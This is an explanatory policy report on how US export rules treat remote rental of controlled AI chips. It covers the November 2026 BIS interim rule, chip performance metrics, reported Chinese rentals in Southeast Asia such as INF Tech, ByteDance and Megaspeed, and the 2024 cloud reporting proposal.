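# Defining what remote access to controlled AI chips should require an export license

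## What a remote-access license rule has to define

Export controls are laws that limit which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave a country, and who abroad may have them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the controls on commercial products and on "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Since October 2022, BIS has used the EAR to restrict China's supply of the most powerful AI chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies use large numbers of these chips for training, which sets an AI model's parameters from data, and for inference, which runs the finished model.

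A company can use controlled AI chips without owning them, because data centers rent them out over the internet by the hour or by the year. A customer in Shanghai can run its programs on machines in Malaysia or Norway. For years the EAR did not clearly restrict this. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, describes the resulting business, "GPU as a service", in which operators put chips in countries where the American rules were looser and sold access to customers in places where the rules were tightest. On November 19, 2026, BIS issued an interim final rule that requires licenses for part of this trade. An interim final rule takes effect at once, while the public can still comment. Deciding which rentals should need a license is harder than deciding which shipments should, mostly because licensing developed around shipments.

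### How export licensing works

A license is BIS's permission for a particular transaction, and most exports do not need one. To find out whether they need one, exporters have to establish five facts listed in BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR*: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and what else the recipient does.

Whether an export needs a license depends first on the item and its destination. BIS lists controlled items in numbered entries on the Commerce Control List. Entry 3A090 covers advanced AI chips and 4A090 covers the computers that contain them; together with some related entries, these are the "controlled chips". For most entries, the exporter looks up the reason for control and the destination country in a table called the Country Chart, where a cross means that the shipment needs a license. Some entries, including 3A090,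 name their destinations directly instead. China, which for this purpose includes Hong Kong, belongs to Group D:5, the EAR's list of arms-embargoed countries, and the chip rules usually name Macau alongside it. Even when a license would otherwise be required, a "license exception" may remove the need for one.

An item that could otherwise be exported without a license may need one because of who will receive it or how it will be used. A requirement based on use is called an end-use control, and it depends on what the exporter knows. The EAR define knowledge broadly to include awareness of a high probability that something is so. BIS infers such awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or willful avoidance of facts.

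The EAR also extend to certain foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software. They can therefore cover the Blackwell chips that NVIDIA, an American firm, designs and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, sending controlled chips to a company requires a license if the company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Group D:5 or Macau, even if the company's own premises are somewhere else. Under this headquarters test, selling 1,000 controlled GPUs to a Chinese retailer for its own server hall in Japan would require a license.

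### Why a rental fits badly

Suppose the retailer rents the same 1,000 GPUs, in the same hall in Japan, from a Japanese operator. The basic definition of an export, in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, is "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", extended to cover releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the country. When the retailer logs in, it sends data to the chips and gets results back, but the chips stay where they are, so neither kind of export occurs. In an advisory opinion, BIS (2009) held that supplying computing capacity is not subject to the EAR because the provider ships and transmits nothing to the user, and it kept to that view in later opinions. The law firm Wiley notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the November 2026 rule narrows this position but does not, on its face, overturn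 it.

Under the 2009 opinion, if the provider sent the customer an unpublished manual explaining how to use the machines, the manual would fall under the EAR, even though the use of the machines did not.

The five facts are hard to apply to a rental. The item is the chip, but the customer only uses it for a while. The destination is the data center, which may be in a country that does not concern BIS. The recipient, in the ordinary sense, is the operator that bought the hardware, but the identities that matter are those of its tenants, who may change from month to month. The operator often cannot see what the tenants are using the chip for. The chip's seller can hardly know, on the day of shipment, who will rent the machine two years later.

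### Measuring a chip

Any rule that reaches beyond single chips needs a unit. BIS already had one, total processing performance (TPP), which it uses to decide whether a chip belongs in entry 3A090 at all. The formula is in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprints the entry:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation, added up over all the processing units on the chip

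MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of "multiply-accumulate" steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Neural networks consist largely of this arithmetic. Data sheets conventionally count each step as two operations, hence the factor of 2. In practice, one can multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle shorter numbers faster, and multiplying by the bit length roughly cancels that advantage. If the results still differ between bit lengths, the highest one counts.

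Many data sheets quote speeds "with sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips over zeros in the data, but BIS requires the speed without it. For the H100, the NVIDIA chip that many data centers bought before Blackwell, the data sheet lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity and, in a footnote, gives the speed without it as half that. The TPP is therefore 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. The 16-bit figures give the same TPP.

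The name "GB200" can refer to a "superchip", which joins two GPUs to an ordinary processor, or to a full rack, NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, which holds 72 GPUs. For one GPU, the Blackwell data sheet from NVIDIA (2025) lists 10,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second with sparsity. Without sparsity the figure is half that, so the TPP is 5,000 × 8 = 40,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis lists speeds without sparsity of 10,000 at 4 bits, 5,000 at 8 and 2,500 at 16, each of which also gives 40,000. A superchip therefore has a TPP of 80,000 and a rack 2,880,000, so a contract for "100 GB200s" could mean two quite different amounts of computing power, depending on whether it counts superchips or racks.

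The strictest part of 3A090 covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a lower TPP whose performance is high relative to their area. The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, and the GB200 GPU's is more than eight times.

TPP suits a rental rule because the figures for different chips can be added together. But it measures speed, so a customer who rents 1,000 GPUs for a day has the same TPP as one who rents them for a year and can do 365 times as much computing. It also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in running large models. NVIDIA projects that a GPU in a GB200 rack will serve one very large language model about 30 times as fast as an H100, although its TPP is only about 2.5 times as high. This is a manufacturer's forecast for a test it chose itself, but even a much smaller speedup would exceed the difference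 in TPP.

### What cloud customers actually rent

"Renting chips" covers a range of services, which differ in how much the customer controls.

The bottom layer is bare servers, where the customer gets whole machines to itself and installs all the software, including the operating system, while the operator supplies power, cooling and a network. The next layer is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), where the customer rents processors, storage and networking, usually as virtual machines that the provider can create and delete in minutes, and runs its own software on them. With managed training, the customer hands over data and instructions, and the provider's system schedules the job on whatever chips are free. With a hosted model API, someone else runs the model, and the customer sends it inputs and gets outputs back without controlling any chips. The top layer is finished software, such as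 a translation program or a photo editor, whose users may not know that an AI chip is involved. BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) addressed this kind of software and found no export of software when foreign users work with a program in the cloud and never download it.

Toward the top of this range, the customer has less control over the hardware and the provider can generally see more of what the customer is doing. A company renting out bare servers may see little besides power consumption and network traffic, whereas the operator of a hosted model can read the requests if it chooses. A rule based on the kind of work is therefore hardest to enforce at the bottom, where a customer can do the most with the chips. Counting compute, by contrast, is easy for a tenant with 32 racks but close to meaningless for an API customer, whose requests run on the same GPUs as thousands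 of others.

### The choices

A rule's trigger is the set of facts that makes a license necessary. Drafting a trigger means deciding how much compute and which work, customers and services it covers, as well as what the license authorizes. Congress has not settled these points. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would give BIS power over remote access and leave the details to later regulations, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains.

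There is a strong case for a threshold in a remote-access rule, although a control on shipments can work without one. Sending a single controlled chip to China requires a license, and the EAR's exception for shipments of limited value is not available for entry 3A090. A remote-access rule with no threshold would cover a Chinese student's company that rents one GPU for an afternoon, and cloud providers would have to check the ownership of every small account. The November 2026 rule sets a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP.

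A numerical threshold means little until the rule also specifies what to measure. TPP measures capacity at a moment, and anyone can read it off a contract. Chip-hours would account for time. The total number of operations in a training run is closer to what the customer gets from it, but someone has to meter the operations, and the total is certain only when the run is over. The rule also has to settle smaller questions, such as whether to count the chips a customer has reserved or those it is using, and how to treat fractions of a chip. An H100 can be split among as many as seven users, each getting a part with a TPP of very roughly 2,300. That is less than half the 4,800 that puts a chip in the strictest part of 3A090 regardless of its size.

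The rule also has to define which of a customer's chips count toward the threshold. A regulator can total the chips within a building, across one provider's buildings, or across every provider that the customer and its sister companies use. A wider count makes it harder to stay under the threshold by splitting an order, but it also makes any single provider less likely to know the total. Splitting hinders training more than it hinders running a finished model. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, and slow links between sites hold them back, while copies of a finished model can run in separate buildings without communicating.

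A trigger based on the kind of work would target the government's concern most directly and would not cover a retailer's recommendation engine, but it requires somebody to know what the work is. The company that asked for the 2009 opinion told BIS that a cloud provider does not see the application its customer runs. Newer hardware can hide the work by design. NVIDIA sells the H100 with "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's whole workload from outsiders. Providers can draw inferences, since thousands of tightly networked chips running at full capacity for weeks are probably training a model, but they would mostly have to rely on what customers declare. A customer can also switch the same chips from permitted to restricted work overnight.

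A rule based on the customer has to define terms such as "a Chinese customer", which could mean a person in China, a Chinese citizen anywhere, an office registered in China or a company with a Chinese parent. In 2009 BIS told the cloud provider that it did not have to ask about users' nationality, and that even the existing ban on helping missile programs in certain countries depended on where the activity took place, not on the user's nationality. The headquarters test applies to the parent company, so it stops a Chinese firm from renting through a Singapore subsidiary. But it treats a supermarket chain and a military contractor alike, and a company that hides its ownership or rents through a middleman may still pass it.

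The rule has to define which services it covers. A rule limited to infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would encourage customers to switch to managed training, which gives them less control but still provides a trained model. A rule covering every service would include office software. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses the phrase "Infrastructure as a Service (including AI model training and inference)", which combines a type of service with two types of work and leaves it unclear whether inference through somebody else's API is included.

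The last choice is whether the license attaches to the access or to the chip. If it attaches to the access, the provider needs permission before it lets the customer in. The rule can then cover installed chips as easily as new ones, but BIS needs legal authority over access, which the bill in Congress would provide. If the license attaches to the chip, the seller, or whoever later transfers the chip, needs permission depending on what it knows about the data center's customers. This is a familiar end-use control, and BIS adopted it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS must still deal with cases where the customers using a chip change long after delivery.

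BIS had tried something similar before, on a small scale. One of its license exceptions let companies ship certain computers abroad on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. When the cloud provider asked about this in 2008, BIS conceded that the condition did not apply where users shared a changing pool of machines and nobody could tell who was using which one. A lab that leases whole racks for a year is easier to trace than users of such a pool, but users of a hosted model are no easier to trace.

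### Six customers

The six hypothetical customers below make the choices easier to compare. They rent only GB200 GPUs, all located outside both the United States and China.

| Customer | What it uses | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese start-up | 8 GPUs | 320,000 |
| 2. Chinese retailer | 1,000 GPUs, for product recommendations | 40,000,000 |
| 3. Chinese AI lab | 2,304 GPUs at one site, for training | 92,160,000 |
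| 4. The same lab | 250 GPUs at each of four sites | 10,000,000 per site, 40,000,000 in all |
| 5. Chinese software firm | An American model, through its API | None that it rents |
| 6. German carmaker | 5,000 GPUs | 200,000,000 |

People who call for a rule usually have in mind a customer like the AI lab with its 32 full racks, so a trigger that missed it would be hard to defend. The start-up tests whether a rule exempts small users. The retailer has far more compute than the start-up but uses it harmlessly, so a rule based on the amount of compute and the customer's headquarters will treat it much like the lab, while a rule based on training will not. If the lab spreads 1,000 GPUs over four sites, whether it needs a license depends on how the rule adds them up. The software firm may benefit greatly from advanced chips without renting any. The carmaker is the largest user of all, but only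 a rule that ignores where the customer comes from would affect it.

Under the 2009 opinion taken alone, none of the six needs a license.

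## Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese AI companies rent chips abroad largely because they cannot buy them. Techzine's *Chinese tech companies train AI models in foreign data centers*, summarizing Financial Times reporting, describes a steady rise in offshore training since April 2025, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training models in Southeast Asian data centers. Renting there complied with the rules at the time, and a data center executive in Singapore quoted by TechSpot called it "an obvious choice" for Chinese customers.

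Cloud providers do not publish how much they rent to Chinese companies. Most public information about these deals comes from journalists, who rely on customs records, company registries and unnamed people involved. Some of the figures below are therefore much more reliable than others.

### INF Tech's racks in Jakarta

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, based on a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes how INF came to use 2,304 GPUs in Indonesia. NVIDIA sold the chips to Aivres, a California company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold them in 32 GB200 racks to the Indonesian telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Indosat installed the racks at its Jakarta site by October 2025 and rented them to INF.

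According to the Journal's sources, Aivres found INF as a customer, and Indosat went ahead with the purchase only after INF had signed. Representatives of Fudan University in Shanghai reportedly joined the negotiations, but the contract was with INF. INF's founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who heads the university's AI institute.

Lawyers considered the arrangement legal, for different reasons at each step. The first sale was between two American companies. According to PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia*, Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres itself was not on the Entity List, BIS's list of organizations that exporters may not supply without a license, and as an American company it only had to follow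 the ordinary export rules. The second sale sent the racks to an Indonesian company, also unlisted, in a country where such companies could buy them. The last step, the rental, was not an export under BIS's 2009 interpretation, and neither INF nor Fudan was on the Entity List. The chips went no farther than Jakarta, although PC Gamer describes them as having made their way to China.

If INF had bought the racks and put them in the same hall, the headquarters test would have been an obstacle, though even that was unclear in 2025. *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (Freifeld, 2026) reported that the Commerce Department had created a possible loophole for such purchases and moved to close it with guidance on May 31, 2026. The guidance dealt with chips that Chinese companies receive abroad and did not address renting.

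INF told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with American export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that all foreign customers go through the same regulation, whether American or Chinese. NVIDIA said that its compliance team had cleared its partners before they received any shipments. These statements would be of little help in applying a rule based on the kind of work, since "finance and health" describes INF's products without specifying what ran on the racks on a given day.

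The deal matches the hypothetical AI lab's in the table of six customers, and its TPP is more than seven times the threshold BIS later chose. A license requirement based on the seller's knowledge could have covered the deal quite easily, because Aivres had found the tenant before selling the racks.

### A Malaysian company with three local directors

Other sellers know less about who will use their servers. *Chinese AI Companies Dodge U.S. Chip Curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) reports that a Beijing technology firm took over a lease on 200 AI servers that a Malaysian data center had set aside for an American cloud company. The seller may have had good reason to expect an American user.

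The main case is an unnamed Chinese AI developer that rented about 300 servers with advanced NVIDIA chips in a Malaysian data center. It first used the data center in July 2024, through a subsidiary in Singapore. Late that year, as NVIDIA and its vendors began to audit chip users more strictly, the data center's operator asked the developer to sign through a Malaysian entity instead, which both companies thought might attract less scrutiny. The developer registered one in Kuala Lumpur, with three Malaysian citizens as directors and an offshore holding company as its parent.

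A license requirement based on where the signatory was registered would have missed this customer twice. The headquarters test would have caught it only if somebody had found out who owned the offshore holding company. The data center plainly knew who owned it, but the chips' seller, which was several intermediaries removed from the tenant, may not have.

A rule that defined "remote" access as use over a network from another country might not cover a developer that sends its engineers to the data center, although the developer would get the same thing out of the chips. In March 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with 15 hard drives in a suitcase, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They loaded 80 terabytes of spreadsheets, images and video clips into the servers and later returned to China with several hundred gigabytes of results,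 including the model's parameters.

### ByteDance's capacity in Malaysia

The largest single rental with a published chip count is ByteDance's. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian provider, to deploy about 36,000 of NVIDIA's Blackwell B200 chips in Malaysia. Aolani would buy the machines from Aivres, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips*. The plan called for about 500 computing systems with 72 chips each, the same number as in the Jakarta racks. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026) mistakenly calls the 500 systems "GPUs".

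These figures describe a plan. Aolani's spokesman told the Journal that the company was operating about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, a twenty-fifth of the reported sum, and Reuters could not immediately verify the story. The story also isn't an accusation of wrongdoing. TechRepublic's *ByteDance's $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* points out that ByteDance was renting from a provider NVIDIA had cleared, which the rules allowed.

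ByteDance has also held talks about more than 7,000 B200s in Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Earlier, The Information reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle in the United States, which the rules also allowed. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks Chinese companies mostly prefer third countries, where the US government has less legal and practical ability to collect intelligence on them.

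ByteDance reportedly wanted the Malaysian chips for research and development and to meet growing demand from customers worldwide. It runs more than a dozen AI apps, including the chatbot Dola and the video tool Dreamina. The same chips could run Dola during the day and train its successor at night. If a rule covered only training, ByteDance would have to keep separate clusters for training and for running its apps, or Aolani would have to measure how much computing went to each, or BIS would have to rely on ByteDance's own account.

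### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International is a Singapore-registered "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and it operates in data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. From its founding in 2023 to November 2025, it imported at least $4.6 billion worth of NVIDIA hardware, around 136,000 chips, more than half of them Blackwells. Bloomberg compiled these totals from Malaysian and Indonesian customs data, and Thairath Online's *Who is Megaspeed?* (2025) summarizes its findings. The import figures are about as reliable as any for this trade. Megaspeed's customers included Alibaba, and renting chips to Alibaba outside China was lawful.

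One of the two suspicions is smuggling, which was illegal long before anyone wrote a rule on rentals. Bloomberg found that the number of chips Megaspeed had imported did not match the data center space it appeared to have, but found no clear evidence that chips had gone to China. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing. NVIDIA said it had inspected the sites several times and accounted for every chip.

The other suspicion is that Megaspeed is really a Chinese company, in which case the headquarters test would have applied to the chips it bought. Megaspeed began as the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company. 7Road sold it to a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Huang Le, Megaspeed's founder. In November 2023 that company sold it to a shell company owned by Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean. Four days later Megaspeed became an official NVIDIA cloud partner. At the end of that year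 it had $5.7 million in cash, about one eight-hundredth of the value of its later imports, and it has not explained where the rest of the money came from. NVIDIA said that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, concluded only that the ultimate owners "may have ties" to China. Thairath Online names Tan as chief executive, but American officials say that in June 2025 they interviewed a chief executive called Alice Huang.

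The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) mentioned that interview in a joint statement of November 16, 2026, which confirmed a criminal investigation. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 and asked NVIDIA for sales records in May 2025. The next month, NVIDIA put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, six months before it publicly vouched for the company's ownership and inventory. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a New York Times report that the inquiry had stalled. The two departments objected to "inaccurate information" in public reporting and said Justice had taken the lead after the June 2025 visit to Megaspeed. *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged neither Megaspeed nor NVIDIA as of November 11, 2026.

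Whatever the investigators find, Megaspeed's business separates roles that Indosat combined. Indosat owned the racks and ran the building. Megaspeed owned chips but rented space from Bridge Data Centers, a company owned by the investment firm Bain Capital. Bridge later removed Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Here the building's owner has a Singaporean customer, and only the chips' owner deals with Alibaba. If a rule told "data centers" to check their customers, the building's owner could comply fully without ever encountering the Chinese user. The definition has to depend on who runs programs on the chips, and it has to say which of the companies involved must apply for the license.

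### How much Chinese companies rent

Analysts have tried to estimate the size of the whole trade, using "H100-equivalents" as the unit. A chip counts as its peak 8-bit speed divided by the H100's, so one H100-equivalent is about 15,800 TPP.

In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria estimated that Chinese companies can remotely use a median of about 1,026,000 H100-equivalents, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. He used a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a random value for each uncertain quantity from a plausible range, adds up the values, and repeats this many times. For the known and suspected clusters, he used a narrow range for INF, whose GPUs journalists had counted, wide ranges for Alibaba's and Tencent's projects, and the widest for a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. He added ranges for data centers in America,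 Europe and the rest of Asia, based on tender documents and press reports, and a multiplier, necessarily a guess, for rentals that nobody has discovered.

On these figures, Chinese companies get more compute from renting abroad than from Chinese-made chips (about 904,000 H100-equivalents), legal imports (460,000) or smuggling (452,000). INF's GPUs make up about half a percent of the rented total, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 would be about 9 percent. In a companion article, ChinaTalk's Nick Corvino estimated that China's AI industry needs 2.8 million H100-equivalents for its workloads, nearly the same as Zakaria's total supply. This lends some support to Zakaria's total but not to the rented share, because Corvino's estimate doesn't depend on where the chips are.

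*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King 2026) gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. King reached the upper bound by starting with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that companies sold from 2022 to 2025. Removing sales to China and to firms that offer no cloud services left 16 million, removing what the leading American AI labs use left 11 million, and sorting through the smaller buyers left 9 million. That figure covers everything available for rent worldwide, and Chinese companies rent only part of it. The lower bound comes from rentals that journalists have confirmed, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate.

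King's lower bound and Zakaria's median are fairly close, but both rely on press reports about Chinese rentals, so both could omit a large cluster that no reporter has found. The best available figure is around a million, and it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Zakaria also doubts that Chinese companies can use the rented chips for large-scale training, because of delays in sending data over long distances. The Carnegie Endowment, however, finds that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented chips in Southeast Asia. Distance would slow a training run split between Jakarta and Johor, but it matters much less when all the chips are in one building and the engineers in Shanghai mostly wait for results.

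### NVIDIA's 51 percent

On November 3, 2026, shortly before BIS issued its rule, the Financial Times reported that NVIDIA had set its own limit, requiring data center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies. The newspaper cited five people familiar with the matter, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*. The limit applied only to new contracts, and NVIDIA's sales staff communicated it verbally. NVIDIA neither confirmed nor denied it. The company had already been tightening its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, where more than half of its previous customers failed an initial review, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*.

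NVIDIA limits the share of a provider's GPUs that can be rented to Chinese customers, whereas a TPP threshold would limit the amount of computing power. A provider with 100,000 GPUs could therefore rent 49,000 to a single Chinese lab, while one with 100 GPUs would break the rule by renting 50 to small Chinese start-ups. If Aolani signed a new contract for ByteDance's 36,000 chips, it would have to find non-Chinese customers for about 37,500 more, but ByteDance's capacity would not shrink.

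The result also depends on the total against which the Chinese share is measured. Stan refers to a share of services, while Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes a revenue threshold. If Indosat could count its entire revenue, including its phone business, one AI start-up would account for very little of it. Counting only rented GPUs could put the company far over the limit. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers*, operators now have to track the Chinese part of their business. With nothing in writing, they have no text to consult on whether a Kuala Lumpur company with three Malaysian directors counts as Chinese.

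The 49 percent allowance may have ended by November 26, a week after the BIS rule. By then, sellers were reportedly refusing to supply neoclouds that rented any capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

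## The 2024 proposal to report large training runs

The Commerce Department first tried to write detailed limits for remote use in January 2024, when it proposed a rule for American providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS). The rule would have required reports, not licenses, and it never took effect. Commerce still had to define the service, the customer and the work. It was considering a measure based on the number of operations in a training run, whereas the November 2026 rule uses the speed of the chips.

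### The October 2023 questions

BIS's October 2023 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, applied the headquarters test to controlled chips and ended with a list of questions for the public. In one, BIS asked what to do about customers who rent IaaS to develop large "dual-use foundation models", meaning general-purpose AI models that could also be dangerous. BIS suggested that thresholds of parameter count, training compute or training data might identify these models. It asked providers how they would find out that a customer was developing one, and how they could comply without changing their business much.

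BIS also asked whether hardware could limit large training runs, an approach that would not require questioning customers. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data freely, but the group's total traffic in at least one direction, in or out, would be capped at one gigabyte per second. Such a group could train small and medium-sized models but would be poorly suited to building a larger cluster, so BIS might exempt it from the chip controls.

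The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, replied to the proposal in detail. CSET (2024) separated two aims: keeping Chinese companies away from controlled chips abroad, and watching for dangerous models, whoever trains them. For the first aim, it advised against restricting rentals, partly because it thought few Chinese companies were renting. It warned that this could change as the chips available outside China improved faster than those inside, and Chinese companies now rent roughly a million H100-equivalents. Its legal reason holds up better. Under the EAR as they stood, BIS could restrict cloud services only through its controls on what Americans do, and a foreign provider could lawfully avoid those controls by keeping Americans off its China sales team.

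CSET thought a compute threshold was an imperfect tool for the second aim, but probably the best one available. A threshold set too low would flag more models than anyone could review, while one set too high would miss smaller models with worrying capabilities. CSET also suggested avoiding capability judgments altogether by treating every large model alike and deciding what to do based on who was training it.

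The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade group, objected that the government was already regulating the subject elsewhere and that overlapping rules would probably undermine American leadership. It was less concerned with where to put the threshold.

In January 2021, President Trump's Executive Order 13984 directed Commerce to require American infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers. On October 30, 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed Commerce to propose, within 90 days, that these providers also report large training runs by foreign customers. BIS's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two requirements in one proposal. Because both orders draw on the president's emergency economic powers, Commerce did not have to argue that renting out a computer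 is an export, and it could leave the 2009 opinion in place.

### Who would have reported what

The proposal defines an IaaS product as one that gives customers processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources on which they can run software "that is not predefined", including operating systems. The definition covers bare servers, virtual machines, managed services and free trials.

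A foreign customer is any customer that is not a "US person". US persons are American citizens and permanent residents, companies organized under American law, and anybody located in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston is therefore a US person, while the German carmaker from the table of six customers is foreign. INF Tech would also have been foreign, even though its founder is an American citizen. Because the reporting duty covered transactions "by, for, or on behalf of" a foreign person, a Chinese company could not have avoided it by signing through a Delaware subsidiary.

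The duty would have applied only to American providers, and Commerce specified that it excluded their foreign subsidiaries. Foreign companies that resold an American provider's service would have had to report through that provider. Indosat owned its racks and did not resell another company's service, so the rule would not have covered its rental to INF. It would have covered ByteDance's rental from Oracle in the United States if ByteDance was training a large enough model.

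Commerce left open how large a training run had to be to require a report. The proposal covered any model whose capabilities could aid malicious cyber activity and that either met the technical conditions of a dual-use foundation model or had other "technical parameters of concern". The definition of a dual-use foundation model mentions "at least tens of billions of parameters" but no amount of compute. Commerce's examples of malicious activity range from finding software vulnerabilities to generating disinformation, which almost any competent chatbot can do. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* said the definition could cover all sufficiently large models. Commerce planned to publish the technical conditions later, in interpretive rules that it would revise as the technology advanced. It said these might include a threshold for pre-training,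 the long first stage in which a model learns from a mass of general data.

The proposed regulation, in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, would have given providers 15 days to report a covered transaction after learning of it. The report would have named the customer and its owners and given the estimated number of operations, the dates of the training run, the type of AI chip and the security arrangements for the finished model's parameters. The customer would not have had to wait for an answer before starting the run. Commerce could separately have restricted or banned particular accounts, but only over malicious cyber activity.

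"Know" had the same broad meaning as in the EAR, so a provider could not have protected itself by refusing to look. It would also have had to describe to Commerce each year the tools it used to detect large training runs. The reporting duty applied to any transaction that "could result" in a covered model, whether or not it did. With fines of up to twice the value of the transaction, a careful provider would probably have reported any doubtful transaction.

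In two of Commerce's four examples, an American company itself trains the model for a foreign client, so a customer could not have avoided the report by switching from bare servers to managed training. In one of these, the company uses machines in somebody else's building, and it must report, not the landlord. That settles who reports in a case like Megaspeed's, where one company owned the chips and another owned the building. In another example, an American investor pays for its stake in a foreign start-up partly in cloud credits and has reason to believe that the start-up will spend them on a large training run. The investor must report as well.

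### 10^26 and 10^20

Executive Order 14110 set interim thresholds that applied while the Commerce Department worked out its own technical conditions (Federal Register, 2023).

The reporting threshold for a training run was 10^26 operations. A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its training data. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens would therefore take roughly 10^26 operations.

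The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. All the machines had to be in a single data center, connected by network links of more than 100 gigabits per second. The network speed requirement excluded machines that shared a building but were too poorly connected to train one model together.

A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical peak, performs 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and at 40 percent of it the run takes about a month.

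Either threshold was enough to require a report from American developers and cluster owners. A company that acquired a sufficiently large cluster had to report its location and total computing power, regardless of how it planned to use the cluster. For foreign customers of IaaS, the order counted a model only if it required more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. Requiring both makes a big difference to the six hypothetical customers in the table, each of which is assumed to rent GB200 GPUs from an American provider, calculate with 8-bit numbers and reach 40 percent of peak speed.

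| Customer | Peak operations per second | Time to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chinese start-up, 8 GPUs | 4 × 10^16 | 198 years |
| 2. Chinese retailer, 1,000 GPUs | 5 × 10^18 | 19 months |
| 3. Chinese AI lab, 2,304 GPUs | 1.2 × 10^19 | 8 months |
| 4. The same lab, 250 GPUs at each of four sites | 1.25 × 10^18 per site | 6 years per site |
| 5. Chinese software firm, API only | None that it rents | Not applicable |
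| 6. German carmaker, 5,000 GPUs | 2.5 × 10^19 | 4 months |
| A cluster at the threshold, 20,000 GPUs | 10^20 | 1 month |

None of the six comes near 10^20, so the lab could have trained on its 32 racks for years and passed 10^26 without meeting the interim test. If Commerce had used only the run threshold, the provider would have had to report the lab if the lab spent more than eight months training a single model, and the carmaker if the carmaker spent more than four.

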